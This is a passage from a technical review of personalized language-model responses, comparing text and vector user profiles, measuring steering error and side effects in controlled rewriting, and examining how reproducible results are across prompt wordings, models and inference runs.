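Training both models clearly helped here, enough to make up for GPT-4o's much greater size. But these scores come from the reward model that was trained with the summarizer, so they are comparable to POPI's results with a tuned generator rather than a frozen one.

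Nam and colleagues also gave their summaries to GPT-4o, which had not trained with the summarizer. Its personalized responses beat its default ones 72% of the time for 308 new users from PRISM, a dataset of real conversations with chatbots. The judge was a reward model trained on what users had said they wanted in a survey. So alternating training doesn't always make summaries useless to other models. Nam and colleagues didn't test GPT-4o with another user's summary, a control like the random token in Huber and colleagues' experiments, which would show how much of the 72% depended on having the right user's summary. Chen and colleagues' ablations don't include this control either.

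Predicting real people's choices was harder. For PRISM users whose other conversations were in the training data, PLUS predicted choices in new conversations with 62.9% accuracy, compared with 59.8% for a reward model that ignored the user. All the personalized reward models did poorly on new users.

A simpler test shows why text might generalize better than a vector. Nam and colleagues trained reward models on users who preferred either cats or dogs, then tested them on users who preferred either birds or rabbits. PLUS predicted 93.7% of the choices correctly. Pasting past choices into the prompt gave 72.5%, and a method that encodes those choices as a vector scored 44.8%, about the same as guessing. The vector method had been perfect on cats and dogs. Its vector presumably separated cat lovers from dog lovers but couldn't represent a liking for rabbits, which a text summary can state directly.

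### Summaries checked against past choices

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to write user summaries without changing any model's parameters. Given a user's past comparisons, a language model generates a possible reason why the user might prefer one response, then predicts the choice. The system discards the explanations that led to wrong predictions. It repeats this on random subsets of the comparisons and keeps the set of explanations that best predicts the same user's other choices. The model then writes a persona from those explanations, and the system selects a few past comparisons to include with it.

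On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare anonymous chatbots, Llama 3.3 70B correctly predicted 56.7% of choices without user information, 53.7% with the persona alone, and 62.0% with the examples, whether or not the persona was included. The margins of error are about 4 points, so these results don't show that the persona helped this model. Personas did help an 8B model, which rose from 53.7% to 59.2% with personas alone when Ryan and colleagues gave it persona-writing instructions they had optimized on the 70B model.

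Accuracy rose by about 0.8 points with each extra comparison, in tests with 2 to 15 comparisons per user. But reward models fine-tuned on thousands of other people's choices were the most accurate. The 70B version scored 71.5% without personalization and 72.2% with personas, a difference well within the margin of error. For these users, a model of general preferences was more accurate than a persona based on a few choices.

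### The argument for text as the interface

Chen and colleagues' case for text as the link between f and g, which Nam and colleagues partly share, rests on four premises:

1. Any language model can read text, so a summary is independent of the generator.
2. Text is expressive enough for people's varied preferences.
3. People can read a summary and see what the system assumes about them.
4. People can edit a summary and correct those assumptions.

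If all four are true, developers should generally prefer text to vectors.

The case for independence is strong in practice. Developers can send text to a commercial model through its API, but adding a soft token or a steering vector requires access to the model's internals, as Huber and colleagues acknowledge. POPI's results with eight other generators also show that the same summaries can be useful to different models. However, a model may be able to read a summary without benefiting from it, as the summaries from alternating training show in an extreme form. Vectors are less restricted than the premise implies. A LoRe vector works with only one reward model, but that reward model can score text from any generator. A company that uses only its own generator may not need independence.

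It is harder to establish whether text or vectors can express more about a user. A text could describe almost any preference, but a summarizer may be unable to describe it or may leave it out. Spotify's podcast recommendations improved when a vector accompanied the text, and Ryan and colleagues' 70B model did better with examples of past choices than with a persona. Words also lose the difference between a brevity weight of 0.7 and one of 0.95. But *Is Active Persona Inference Necessary for Aligning Small Models to Personal Preferences?* (2025) found that a vector method compressed a few examples of a user's preferences well and encoded contrasts in meaning poorly. A system can also pass the generator both a vector and a summary.

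Readable summaries can still be poor descriptions. One of POPI's Roleplay users was a Romanian civil engineer interested in sustainability, but the trained summary for this user mentions neither engineering nor sustainability. It reads like a chatbot's introduction, saying that it can answer questions on health, technology, travel and other topics. Chen and colleagues explain that when the signals are weak, the KL penalty pulls the summarizer back towards its original behavior. Ryan and colleagues compared personas with what PRISM users had said they wanted from a chatbot. A judge model found a strong match for 56.1% of the 70B model's personas, but it also found one for 46–47% of personas paired with a random user. A vague persona can match many people, so a user's agreement with one is weak evidence that it describes them well.

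Editing a text summary could remove unwanted preferences. In POPI's summary for a simulated middle-school student, one of the qualities of preferred responses is that they "may lack technical jargon or technical accuracy". In the response that Chen and colleagues print for this student, the thermostat turns on the heating when the room is too hot. This is one example from a small model, and the summary may not have caused the mistake. But a user or developer who saw the line about accuracy could delete it, whereas it would be very hard to find and remove the same preference from a vector. Song and colleagues' strength setting α, for example, only scales the whole user vector.

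Unless the system saves a user's edit to the summary, the summarizer may write the same line again when it reruns on the same signals. A generator tuned only on the summarizer's wording may also respond less well to the user's. Nam and colleagues raise the possibility of letting users edit or remove information, but neither they nor Chen and colleagues tested whether people's edits improve the responses.

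Readable summaries also create a privacy problem, because an application that uses another company's generator sends that company a plain description of the user. The POPI summaries that Chen and colleagues inspected were mostly about style and topics, but nothing in the training objective keeps out personal facts such as age or health. Chen and colleagues suggest letting users redact summaries before the application sends them, or running the models on the user's own device. Vectors are harder to read, but this gives limited protection. Huber and colleagues cite work on adapters that make user vectors interpretable, and a user can't check a vector for sensitive information before it leaves the device.

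*Prefix-Tuning* (2021) notes that a company that trains a separate prefix for each user can remove a user by deleting that prefix, without affecting anyone else's. This doesn't work for vectors produced by a shared network, such as Persona-Plug's, or for summaries written by a trained summarizer. If the nurse's choices were part of the training data, the summarizer's parameters would still reflect those choices after the nurse's summary was deleted.

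## Reliability: whether the output matches the requested values

An unreliable system may change a requested attribute by the wrong amount, or change something that wasn't requested. Chang and colleagues measure both failures in text rewriting, where a model receives a text and a request such as "make this harder to read". For a chatbot, the response the model would write without the record could serve as the original text.

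### Steering error, miscalibration and orthogonality

Suppose a program scores every text from 0 to 1 on each attribute. Let a₀ be the scores of the original text, a* the requested scores and â the scores of the output. The requested change is d* = a* − a₀, the actual change is d̂ = â − a₀, and the error is e = a* − â. The error has a part e∥, parallel to the requested change, and a part e⊥, at right angles to it. If ‖ ‖ stands for the length of a vector, the measures are:

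steering error = ‖e‖

miscalibration = ‖e∥‖ / ‖d*‖

orthogonality = ‖e⊥‖ / ‖d̂‖

For example, the nurse has a draft that scores 0.4 for reading difficulty and 0.5 for formality, and wants a difficulty of 0.7 with the same formality. The model returns a text that scores 0.6 and 0.8. The requested change is (0.3, 0), the actual change is (0.2, 0.3), and the error is (0.1, −0.3).

| Measure | Calculation | Value |
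|---|---|---|
| Steering error | √(0.1² + 0.3²) | 0.32 |
| Miscalibration | 0.1 / 0.3 | 0.33 |
| Orthogonality | 0.3 / √(0.2² + 0.3²) | 0.83 |

The model made two thirds of the requested change in difficulty, but it changed formality even more, which nobody had asked for.

All three measures are zero for a perfect output. Miscalibration is the same for an overshoot and an equal undershoot, so a difficulty of 0.8 would also give 0.33. Orthogonality is the sine of the angle between the requested and actual changes, so it depends on direction, not size. If the output had scored 0.41 for difficulty and 0.53 for formality, its orthogonality would be 0.95, worse than before, even though formality rose by only 0.03. A model that made the text easier instead of harder, and changed nothing else, would have an orthogonality of zero.

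### Results on 2,048 rewriting requests

Chang and colleagues measured four attributes with formulas, so that a judge model's mistakes would not affect the scores of the model under test. They measured reading difficulty with the Flesch–Kincaid grade, which estimates a US school grade from sentence length and syllables per word. They measured formality with the Heylighen–Dewaele score, which rises with nouns, adjectives and prepositions and falls with pronouns, verbs and interjections. The other two attributes are length in words and variety of vocabulary. Each scale covers the middle 95% of the 8,303 texts they collected, so a step of 0.1 is about one school grade of difficulty, or 143 words of length.

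The test has 64 texts from news sites, Reddit, novels and recaps of TV episodes, with 32 goals for each. Every goal changes three attributes by up to 0.7 and leaves the fourth unchanged. Chang and colleagues sampled the goals evenly, so unusual requests such as "more formal but shorter" count as much as common ones such as "more formal and longer".

Llama-3.3-70B had a median steering error of 0.452, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better at 0.429. Picking random levels gave 0.770. A rough calculation from the sampling rules suggests that returning the text unchanged would give 0.6 to 0.7, so these models covered only about a third of the distance to the requested values. If an error of 0.452 were spread evenly over the four attributes, it would include misses of about 2.3 school grades and 320 words.

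Larger models were better at changing attributes by the right amount. Median miscalibration was 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.455 for Llama 3.1 70B. Side effects, measured by orthogonality, improved much less with size. Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest median orthogonality of any model, 0.718, which corresponds to a 46-degree angle between the requested and actual changes. Changes in random directions would have a median of about 0.91 in four dimensions.

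The formulas may not match what readers notice, so some of the measured error may be invisible to them. Chang and colleagues had a small judge model compare original texts with their rewrites. Its judgments about which was harder to read, or more formal, matched the formulas in 73% of cases. Agreement was 84% for length and 67% for vocabulary.

### Better prompts, repeated sampling and reinforcement learning

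Chang and colleagues first tried to reduce the error by changing the prompt. Their usual prompt told the model not to change anything else in the text. For Llama 3.1 8B, removing that instruction and adding specific advice, such as combining short sentences, cut median miscalibration from 0.667 to 0.444. Having the model plan its edits, or giving it a scale from 1 to 10, helped only slightly. Orthogonality stayed high under every prompt, including those that forbade other changes.

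They then tried best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N responses and a program keeps the one with the lowest steering error. With four attempts, the 8B model's median error was 0.404, lower than any larger model achieved in one attempt, and its orthogonality was 0.673. The model can evidently write more accurate versions but rarely does. After that, doubling N never reduced the median error by more than 0.031. The method also needs a program that can score each candidate, which is easy for word counts but hard for humour.

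Reinforcement learning can make those rare responses more common. Chang and colleagues trained the 8B model on requests to change only difficulty or only formality. The table gives averages on new texts. These requests were simpler than those in the main test, so the two sets of figures are not comparable.

| Llama 3.1 8B | Steering error | Miscalibration | Orthogonality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.300 | 0.986 | 0.147 |
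| Before training, best of 128 | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
| Trained to reduce steering error | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |
| Trained to reduce miscalibration only | 0.210 | 0.542 | 0.366 |
| Trained to reduce orthogonality only | 0.386 | 1.463 | 0.025 |

Training on the full steering error brought the amount of change much closer to what was requested. Returning every text unchanged gives a miscalibration of exactly 1, so the untrained model's 0.986 was hardly better than doing nothing. The untrained model copied 13.2% of the texts word for word, and the trained model stopped doing this. But average orthogonality rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160, in part because copied texts have no side effects and so lower the untrained model's average.

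Chang and colleagues also conclude that training made difficulty and formality more independent of each other. Orthogonality went from 0.216 to 0.322 for requests that moved both attributes in the same direction, and from 0.330 to 0.317 for requests that moved them in opposite directions. The gap closed mainly because results got worse for the same-direction requests, which had been easier.

In one example, the trained model had to make a text less formal. It added slang and filler, changing "thrust into the limelight" to "totally getting roasted". The filler lengthened the average sentence from 23 words to 33, which raised the reading grade from 9.9 to 12.6. This is a side effect according to the reading-grade formula, though many readers would probably find the slangy version no harder to read.

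Reinforcement learning has little to reward when a model almost never shows the requested behaviour. In *VSPO*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) address this by applying steering vectors of different strengths during training, so the responses vary in traits such as verbosity and technical expertise. They report better control of these traits with no loss of accuracy on mathematics and general knowledge questions.

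### Model error, vague words and correlated attributes

Chang and colleagues conclude that current models are not steerable, largely because of side effects. However, some of the error could come from prompts that don't specify an exact amount, and some from attributes that occur together in ordinary writing.

Chang and colleagues reduce the first problem by scoring changes in the same broad bands as the words in their prompts, but a model may still understand "slightly" differently from the researchers. In *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, Tabach (2026) asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to increase the share of working time a team spends on a task, using one of ten words from "slightly" to "drastically" in each prompt. The ten words produced only five different median values. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%, while "moderately" gave 45%. When the prompt included the current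 share, that number often mattered more than the word. From a current share of 75%, for example, every word typically led to 80%. But when Tabach asked for an exact number, the model always used it.

Copying a number into a settings field is much easier than writing prose with a given property. *RephQA* (2025), a test of answers to public health questions, asked models to write at a Flesch–Kincaid grade of 6. Most struggled, often writing text that was too difficult or leaving out qualifiers when they simplified. *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (2026) found that control gets worse as requests become more tightly specified. Exact numbers therefore don't remove miscalibration. Vague amounts also can't explain most side effects, because neither "slightly harder" nor "much harder" specifies formality.

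Correlations between attributes explain more of the error. Difficulty and formality usually move together, and Llama-3.3-70B's median steering error was 0.404 when a request moved them in the same direction and 0.535 when it moved them in opposite directions. The difference is only about a quarter of the larger error, so this correlation can't be the main cause.

Chang and colleagues also tested whether the correlations come from the source texts. They fitted a statistical model that predicts each rewrite's scores from the source text and the request, then checked which attributes were still correlated in the part of the scores it didn't explain. Several pairs of attributes were positively correlated in the source texts but negatively correlated in the unexplained part. Chang and colleagues take this as a sign that the language model adds correlations of its own. It may have learned them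 from its training data, which they didn't compare with the rewrites.

The nurse in the example record wants fairly difficult text in short answers, which is an unusual combination. *APM* scored model responses on many style attributes and looked for groups of attributes that vary together. In the largest group, more verbose responses tended to use more sophisticated vocabulary. A model that follows this pattern will tend to miss either the difficulty or the length the nurse requested.

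Reinforcement learning cut the average error by 60%, from 0.300 to 0.119, with the same kind of prompts and the same measured attributes, so more than half of the error in this simpler test was not inherent in the task. Part of that gain presumably came from learning what Chang and colleagues meant by "slightly" and "much", and errors in interpreting those words are arguably due to the prompt rather than the model. The sources of error overlap too much to separate exactly.

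### Personality levels set by number

Formulas for reading difficulty can't measure traits such as extraversion, so researchers often use questionnaires. In *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts*, Cho and Cheong (2025) wrote a value from 0 to 100 into the prompt for each of five traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. They raised one trait in steps of ten, kept the others at 50, and had the model fill in standard personality questionnaires. The correlation between requested and measured values was generally above 0.85. One exception was openness in Llama 3 8B, where the correlation was 0.486 with a short description of the traits and 0.823 with a more detailed one.

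A high correlation, like a high Kendall's tau, doesn't mean that the values match. If a model moves only halfway from 50 to each requested value, for example, the correlation is a perfect 1, but every request except 50 gets the wrong level. The root mean squared error (RMSE), which measures the typical size of a miss, does detect this. In *FATE-5*, Cho, Kim and Cheong (2026) report both measures for numeric prompts, and compare them with a method that converts the five values into soft tokens:

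| Model | Correlation, numeric prompt | RMSE, numeric prompt | RMSE, trained soft tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.93 | 20.7 | 10.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.86 | 18.0 | 8.9 |
| OLMo 2 13B | 0.65 | 25.4 | 12.4 |

A model that always scored 50 would have an RMSE of 28.9. Numeric prompts moved traits in the right direction, but their RMSE was only 12% to 38% lower than that.

The soft tokens roughly halved the error, but they had an advantage on this measure because their training included answering other personality questionnaires. The difference was smaller in conversation. People read dialogues between two Llama 3 agents and picked the agent with more of a given trait. They were right 78.7% of the time with soft tokens, 78.5% with steering vectors and 73.3% with numeric prompts, where guessing would give 50%. They rated the dialogues' naturalness at 67.8 out of 100 with soft tokens,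 74.4 with numeric prompts and only 20.2 with steering vectors.

Chittem, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *SAC*, tested larger models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on 16 traits. They first used descriptions with no levels, which sometimes had the opposite effect: describing a warm person lowered Claude's warmth score from 4.9 to 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Prompts that set one of five levels and described it with adjectives controlled the traits more consistently. Changing one trait also changed closely related ones, which is a side effect for a user who asked to change only one. Chittem and colleagues interpret this as a sign that models have learned how human traits are related.

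How far a prompt can move a trait may also depend on the model's default. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) found that prompts clearly raised openness and neuroticism but had less effect on conscientiousness and agreeableness. Cho and Cheong, by contrast, got their weakest results for neuroticism. The two findings are compatible if models score low on neuroticism by default, because a large increase can still leave a low score. Without a personality prompt, all three models that Chittem and colleagues tested scored at least 4.6 for warmth and at most 2.2 for anxiety. The warmth scores leave little room for a prompt to raise them.

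### Several preferences at once

Most user records set more than one value. The survey *From Instruction to Output* (2026) concludes that prompts work well for a single style attribute, but with several attributes the output often favours one over the others. *C³TG* (2025) reports three case studies in which prompts with several numerical targets produced fluent stories that missed at least one target. Much of the evidence doesn't cover combinations of attributes, because most work on graded control adjusts only one, as *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both* (2026) points out.

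The most detailed results are for rules that a program can check, such as "exactly three paragraphs" or "avoid the letter e". Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models up to 12 such rules at a time. The average pass rate for each rule fell slowly with the number of rules k:

pass rate ≈ 72.0% × 0.922ᵏ⁻¹

As the number of rules grew, the share of responses that followed every rule fell much faster than the average rate for individual rules. With eight rules, the models followed each rule 40.7% of the time on average, but followed all eight only 5.7% of the time.

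Vasileva found that failures were nearly independent, so a model's chance of following every rule is roughly the product of its chances of following each one. If a model follows each of five rules 90% of the time, it will follow all five about 59% of the time (0.9⁵). The averages over all 15 models don't multiply this way, because they mix strong and weak models.

GPT-5.5 did best, following every rule in at least half of its responses when given up to six rules. Claude 4.7 Opus managed five, and 12 of the 15 models managed two at most. Planning before writing made no difference. Letting a model correct itself, or keeping the best of five attempts, raised the limit by only one or two rules.

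Preferences are less strict than these rules. A 48-word response fails a rule that requires 50 words, but a user who wants short answers would hardly mind. When Vasileva gave partial credit for near misses, the average score rose from 46.4% to 74.6% for Llama 3.1 405B and from 79.8% to 87.2% for GPT-5.5. But performance fell twice as fast on rules about response structure as on rules about individual words. Brevity and reading level are also properties of the whole response, so they may be among the harder preferences to combine.

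Long lists of rules are even harder for models to follow. In *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), none of five models wrote a response that followed every rule when the prompt contained 80 or more. A system that turned all 90 of AlignX's preference dimensions into separate instructions would exceed that number.

Judge models may underestimate these failures. In *Instruction Capacity*, Kutomanov (2026) cites an experiment by Harada and colleagues with ten instructions per request, in which the success rate was 65.7% when a judge model scored the outputs and 21.3% when a program did. Luo and colleagues also used a judge model to find that ratings fall as the number of preferences grows, so the real decline may be steeper.

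The strongest models Vasileva tested can probably handle a record with four or five simple settings better than the models Chang and colleagues tested. But Vasileva measured only whether responses followed the rules, so the results don't show whether newer models have fewer side effects. The questionnaire results for numeric trait levels also come from models that are small or old by 2026 standards.

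An application that needs an exact level can measure each response and ask for a revision if the level is wrong. *A Closed-Loop Control Architecture for Reliable Constraint Satisfaction in LLM Text Generation* (2026) proposes this for reading difficulty, because earlier studies found that a single attempt moves text towards the requested level but often misses it. The system combines several readability measures so that the model can't pass by exploiting one formula. It also checks that the response keeps the original content, because a model could simplify a leaflet about insulin by leaving out the difficult parts.

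## Reproducibility: the same variables under other wordings, runs and models

Measurements of reliability come from particular prompts, models and runs. Suppose a developer has found a template that makes one model write at the nurse's reading level. If the developer later rewords the template or switches to another model, the responses may change even though the nurse's record stays the same.

### Reproducibility as invariance

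Let R and R′ be two renderings of the same record, such as "Keep answers short" and "Answers should be short". A model is perfectly reproducible across them if

p(y | x, R(u)) = p(y | x, R′(u)) for every response y

This condition compares two descriptions of the same user, whereas the condition for no interference, which has a similar form, compares different users. In practice, a tester picks a measurable property, such as word count, and compares its distribution under the two wordings.

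Someone has to judge which wordings are equivalent. Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026), in *The Unsampled Truth*, point out that exact equivalence would be a useless standard, because wordings that a model can't tell apart would never produce a measurable difference. They instead use wordings that researchers might realistically choose. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) treats sensitivity to surface wording as a failure of "parallel-forms reliability", a term from psychological testing for agreement between two versions of one test. This report calls that agreement reproducibility.

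Responses to the same record can differ for four reasons: the wording or format of the prompt, random sampling and rounding errors, a change of model, and a profile that a model writes differently each time. A test needs to vary one of these and measure the others. Suppose answers average 80 words with one template and 120 with another, with a standard deviation of 30 words for each. If half the answers come from each template, the total variance is 30² + 20² = 1,300. Wording accounts for 400 of that, or 31%, and sampling accounts for the rest.

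### POPI's template test

In their main experiments, Chen and colleagues put the preference summary first, then an instruction, then the request. They repeated the ELIX test on eight generators with a second set of templates, which had the instruction first, different headings, and a system prompt about adapting to user preferences. The table shows how the win rates changed, in percentage points.

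| User information | Average change | Average size of change, ignoring direction | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw comparisons | −0.3 | 3.2 | −9.0 (Mistral Small) |
| Untrained summary | −1.5 | 2.1 | −5.3 (DeepSeek-R1) |
| POPI summary | +1.2 | 3.1 | +6.2 (GPT-4o mini) |

The averages changed by at most 1.5 points, and the three methods stayed in the same order. But the changes were small partly because increases on some generators cancelled out decreases on others.

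Even the larger changes may not come from the wording. Each win rate is based on 200 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 5 to 7 points. The test didn't rerun the original templates, which would have shown how far the win rates move by chance. The unpersonalized baseline also got a new template, so a change that improved or worsened both sets of responses equally wouldn't show up in the win rate.

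A stable average is even weaker evidence that the result is stable for an individual user. Each comparison in this test involved a different user. If a method wins for 64% of users under both templates, it may be winning for the same users each time, or 36% of users may have gone from a win to a loss and another 36% from a loss to a win.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, found a similar pattern with exam questions instead of users. They tested Gemma 2 9B with 12 templates on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions. Its accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 0.5 points across templates. But when people checked its answers to 50 of the questions, 14% of the questions were answered right with some templates and wrong with others. On GPQA Diamond, a harder set, the figure was 48%.

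### Wording, layout and position

Chen and colleagues changed the wording, headings and order all at once. To see which kinds of change matter most, Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, altered multiple-choice prompts in one way at a time. They measured consistency as the share of variants that produced the most common answer, so 9 matching answers out of 12 would score 0.75. The averages for models from four families were:

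| Change to the prompt | Questions with a correct answer | Opinion questions |
|---|---|---|
| Near-synonyms | 0.938 | 0.933 |
| Paraphrased instruction | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Spacing, casing and layout | 0.873 | 0.743 |
| Order of the answer options | 0.485 | 0.328 |

These prompts contained no user records. But personalized responses, like opinions, have no answer key, so switching a template from sentences to key-value lines may be riskier than replacing a word with a synonym.

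Schwager and colleagues did include user descriptions. They had 13 open models, with up to 14 billion parameters, answer a personality questionnaire as each of five people. They used five equivalent wordings of each description, the task instruction and each question, and five sets of labels for the answer options, such as 1–5 or A–E. In most models, rewording the description changed the answers less than changing the instruction or the labels did. A developer who edits only the instruction may therefore change the output more than one who rewords the profile.

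They also compared these effects with the effect of the person described:

artifact share = (variation explained by wording and labels) / (variation explained by wording, labels and person)

If the person explains 30% of the variation in answers and the wording and labels together explain 40%, the artifact share is 40/70, or 57%. For some questions the share was above 50% even in the largest models, so the wording and labels affected the answers more than the person did. The five descriptions may have contained little relevant to some questions, which would raise the share.

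Some changes to a prompt's format greatly change the output. In *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025) had models describe themselves as people from various demographic groups. When a prompt began in the style of "Think of a Hispanic woman", 69.5% of Gemma 3 27B's self-descriptions for Hispanic personas were not in English. When the prompt presented the same facts as an interview, all of the self-descriptions were in English. By contrast, switching between two phrasings of the same format had no significant effect on how much stereotyped vocabulary varied between groups.

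Smaller wording changes can alter the size of an effect without reversing it. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) examines how a model's advice changes when it takes on the persona of a native speaker of some language. Adding that the person "grew up using" or "currently uses" the language changed the size of the main effects and sometimes their statistical significance, but didn't reverse them.

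Results may also depend on where the prompt places the user information and how it identifies the user. In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) indicated users' age, gender or ethnicity to seven models in six ways, including names and explicit statements. They tested for differences between groups in 24 combinations of task and attribute, and found significant differences in one combination with names in the system prompt and in 20 with explicit statements in the user prompt. These two conditions differ in both cue and position, so the gap can't be attributed to position alone. Weeber and colleagues believe that user prompts have more influence because they come later, but acknowledge that an earlier study found more bias when the information was in the system prompt.

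Despite these differences, the results for any two cues had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.96. Much of that agreement probably comes from the questions, since a senior engineer, for example, will get a higher salary recommendation than a trainee whatever the cue. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, removed this effect by subtracting each question's average answer without user information. The changes that remained depended more on the kind of cue than on the racial group. Their average correlation was about 0.66 between different cues for the same group, and 0.98 between Black and White users with the same cue.

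These cues are not interchangeable, because a name is weaker evidence of a user's race than an explicit statement. When Tonneau and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to infer users' race, it identified Black users in 99.3% of prompts with an explicit statement, but in at most 35.6% of those with a name. Two studies with "ethnicity" as their user variable may therefore test quite different inputs.

*CURP* (2026) reduces sensitivity to wording by converting a user's history into entries from a fixed codebook before generation, so that similar histories tend to get the same entries. When a language model paraphrased the histories of 100 users, CURP's headlines changed less than those from the other methods tested. But removing the codebook step slightly improved most quality scores.

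### Sensitivity that comes from scoring

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the reported sensitivity to prompts comes from how researchers score answers. Log-likelihood scoring, a common method, compares the probabilities a model assigns to the answer options without evaluating a full response. Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 25% to 90% across the 12 templates under this method, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The 0.5 points reported above came from a judge model that scored the full responses. The ranking of four open models was also much more stable with the judge, as the average correlation between templates rose from 0.30 to 0.92.

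The gain doesn't depend on a judge model. On mathematics problems, a program that recognized equivalent expressions gave results about as stable as the judge's. Schwager and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be affected, because they too measured probabilities instead of reading written answers.

This argument is strongest for questions where many phrasings of an answer are equally correct. But in personalized responses, the user has often asked for a change in phrasing. A judge that ignores phrasing would count two correct explanations of insulin as the same, even if only one is at reading level 4.

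### Random sampling and rounding errors

A temperature setting controls how often a model picks less probable tokens. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that responses often differ between runs even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most probable token and should give the same response every time. Accuracy and response length varied across 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size.

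The cause is rounding. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it adds from left to right, each small number disappears in rounding and the total is 1.00. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and the total rounds to 1.01. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains that commercial services process many users' requests in one batch, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. If two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and every later token depends on that choice. The nurse's response can therefore depend on how many other people are using the service.

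Running the model with 32-bit numbers, which are more precise than the usual 16-bit ones, nearly eliminated the variation. Programs that always add numbers in the same order can also produce identical outputs. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measures token probabilities, which can reveal numerical differences that haven't yet changed the text.

Rounding matters less at higher temperatures, because a tiny change in a probability barely affects the distribution of responses. Random sampling is then the bigger problem for a tester, because it can hide or imitate an effect of wording. Suppose two templates each produce a short enough answer half the time. With 20 responses per template, the observed rates could differ by 30 percentage points by chance, while with 200 the difference would mostly stay below 10 points.

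### Changes of model

The eight generators in Chen and colleagues' tests differed far more from one another than the two sets of templates did. The Roleplay averages reported earlier conceal a wide spread of win rates:

| Generator | Raw comparisons | Untrained summary | POPI summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 70.3% | 66.3% | 57.5% |
| Mistral Small | 66.8% | 68.6% | 47.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 52.2% | 53.5% | 59.1% |
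| DeepSeek-R1 | 47.7% | 58.2% | 62.9% |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 34.8% | 31.3% | 48.2% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 34.6% | 39.9% | 51.3% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 23.7% | 22.4% | 56.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 14.0% | 40.7% | 37.6% |

A developer who tested raw comparisons on Mistral Large would have found a clear benefit, but after a switch to Claude 4 Sonnet, the same text would have made most responses worse than those written without user information. POPI's summaries narrowed the gap between the best and worst generators from 56 points to 25, but they fell below the unpersonalized baseline on three models. The margins of error are about 7 points, so only the result for Claude is clearly below 50%.

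Claude's low figures don't mean that its personalized responses were worse than Mistral's, only that they were worse than its own defaults.

Providers can also change the system prompt without changing the model. Neumann and colleagues describe how, within months, Anthropic's published system prompts went from permitting some creative writing with sexual or violent themes to prohibiting graphic content. The July 2025 edits to Grok's system prompt all came within one week.

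### Profiles that differ each time

When a model writes the profile, the distribution of responses for a user with signals s is an average over the profiles it might write:

p(y | x, s) = Σ p(z | s) · p(y | x, z), summed over every profile z

Suppose 80% of the profiles a model might write for the nurse mention brevity, and the generator gives short answers only when the profile mentions it. If the application writes a new profile for every conversation, the nurse gets short answers in about 80% of conversations. If it writes one profile and saves it, the nurse has an 80% chance of always getting short answers and a 20% chance of never getting them. Across many similar users, both systems give short answers about 80% of the time, so their average scores would look the same.

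Chen and colleagues reuse one summary per user, which makes that user's responses more consistent but also keeps a bad summary in use. None of their six ablations compares several summaries written for the same user.

Retraining the summarizer could change the summaries as well. Chen and colleagues used only one training seed, 42, the number that determines the random choices made during training. On ELIX, the summaries averaged 53 tokens with β at 0.01, 146 at 0.05 and 119 at 0.1. Some of this rise and fall may be due to chance, and measuring how much would require training with other seeds.

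### What a reproducible study records

Lutz and colleagues call on researchers to document and justify how they describe people in prompts. For a study of the example record, someone who wanted to repeat the work would need the following:

| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Schema | The values each variable can take, which end of the reading scale is harder, and what "unset" means |
| Template | The exact text, including headings, punctuation and the instruction next to the profile |
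| Order and placement | The order of the fields, and whether they are in the system, developer or user message |
| Model | The dated version and the dates of the runs, plus the hardware, number format and batch size if known |
| Sampling | Temperature and other settings, the number of responses per prompt, and the seed if there is one |
| Profile | The saved text, the model and prompt that wrote it, and whether the system reuses or rewrites it |
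| Judge | The model version, its prompt, what it was told about the user, and the order of the two responses |
| Training | The seeds and the number of separate runs |

Chen and colleagues published their templates, judge prompt and code, and randomized the order in which the judge saw the responses. Weeber and colleagues name the dated version of GPT-4o mini they used. Kamal and colleagues identify their models only by family and recommend that future studies give exact versions.

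The results also need to stay separate for each condition. Tonneau and colleagues recommend reporting every cue's result and the range across cues instead of one pooled figure. If they had used only one cue per test, the direction of a racial difference would have been the opposite of what most cues showed 32.4% of the time. Schwager and colleagues suggest averaging a model's answers over many equivalent prompts to remove the effects of wording. This could give a better estimate of the model's general tendency, but an application normally sends only one of those prompts, so its users get the answer to that particular wording.

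Researchers may not be able to repeat a run exactly on a hosted model, even with a complete record. Tonneau and colleagues could not set a seed for GPT-5.2 because OpenAI's API didn't support one. Providers can also change or withdraw a model at any time. Researchers who save the full responses can at least score them again with another judge.

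## Effects of user profiles on accuracy, relevance and range of answers

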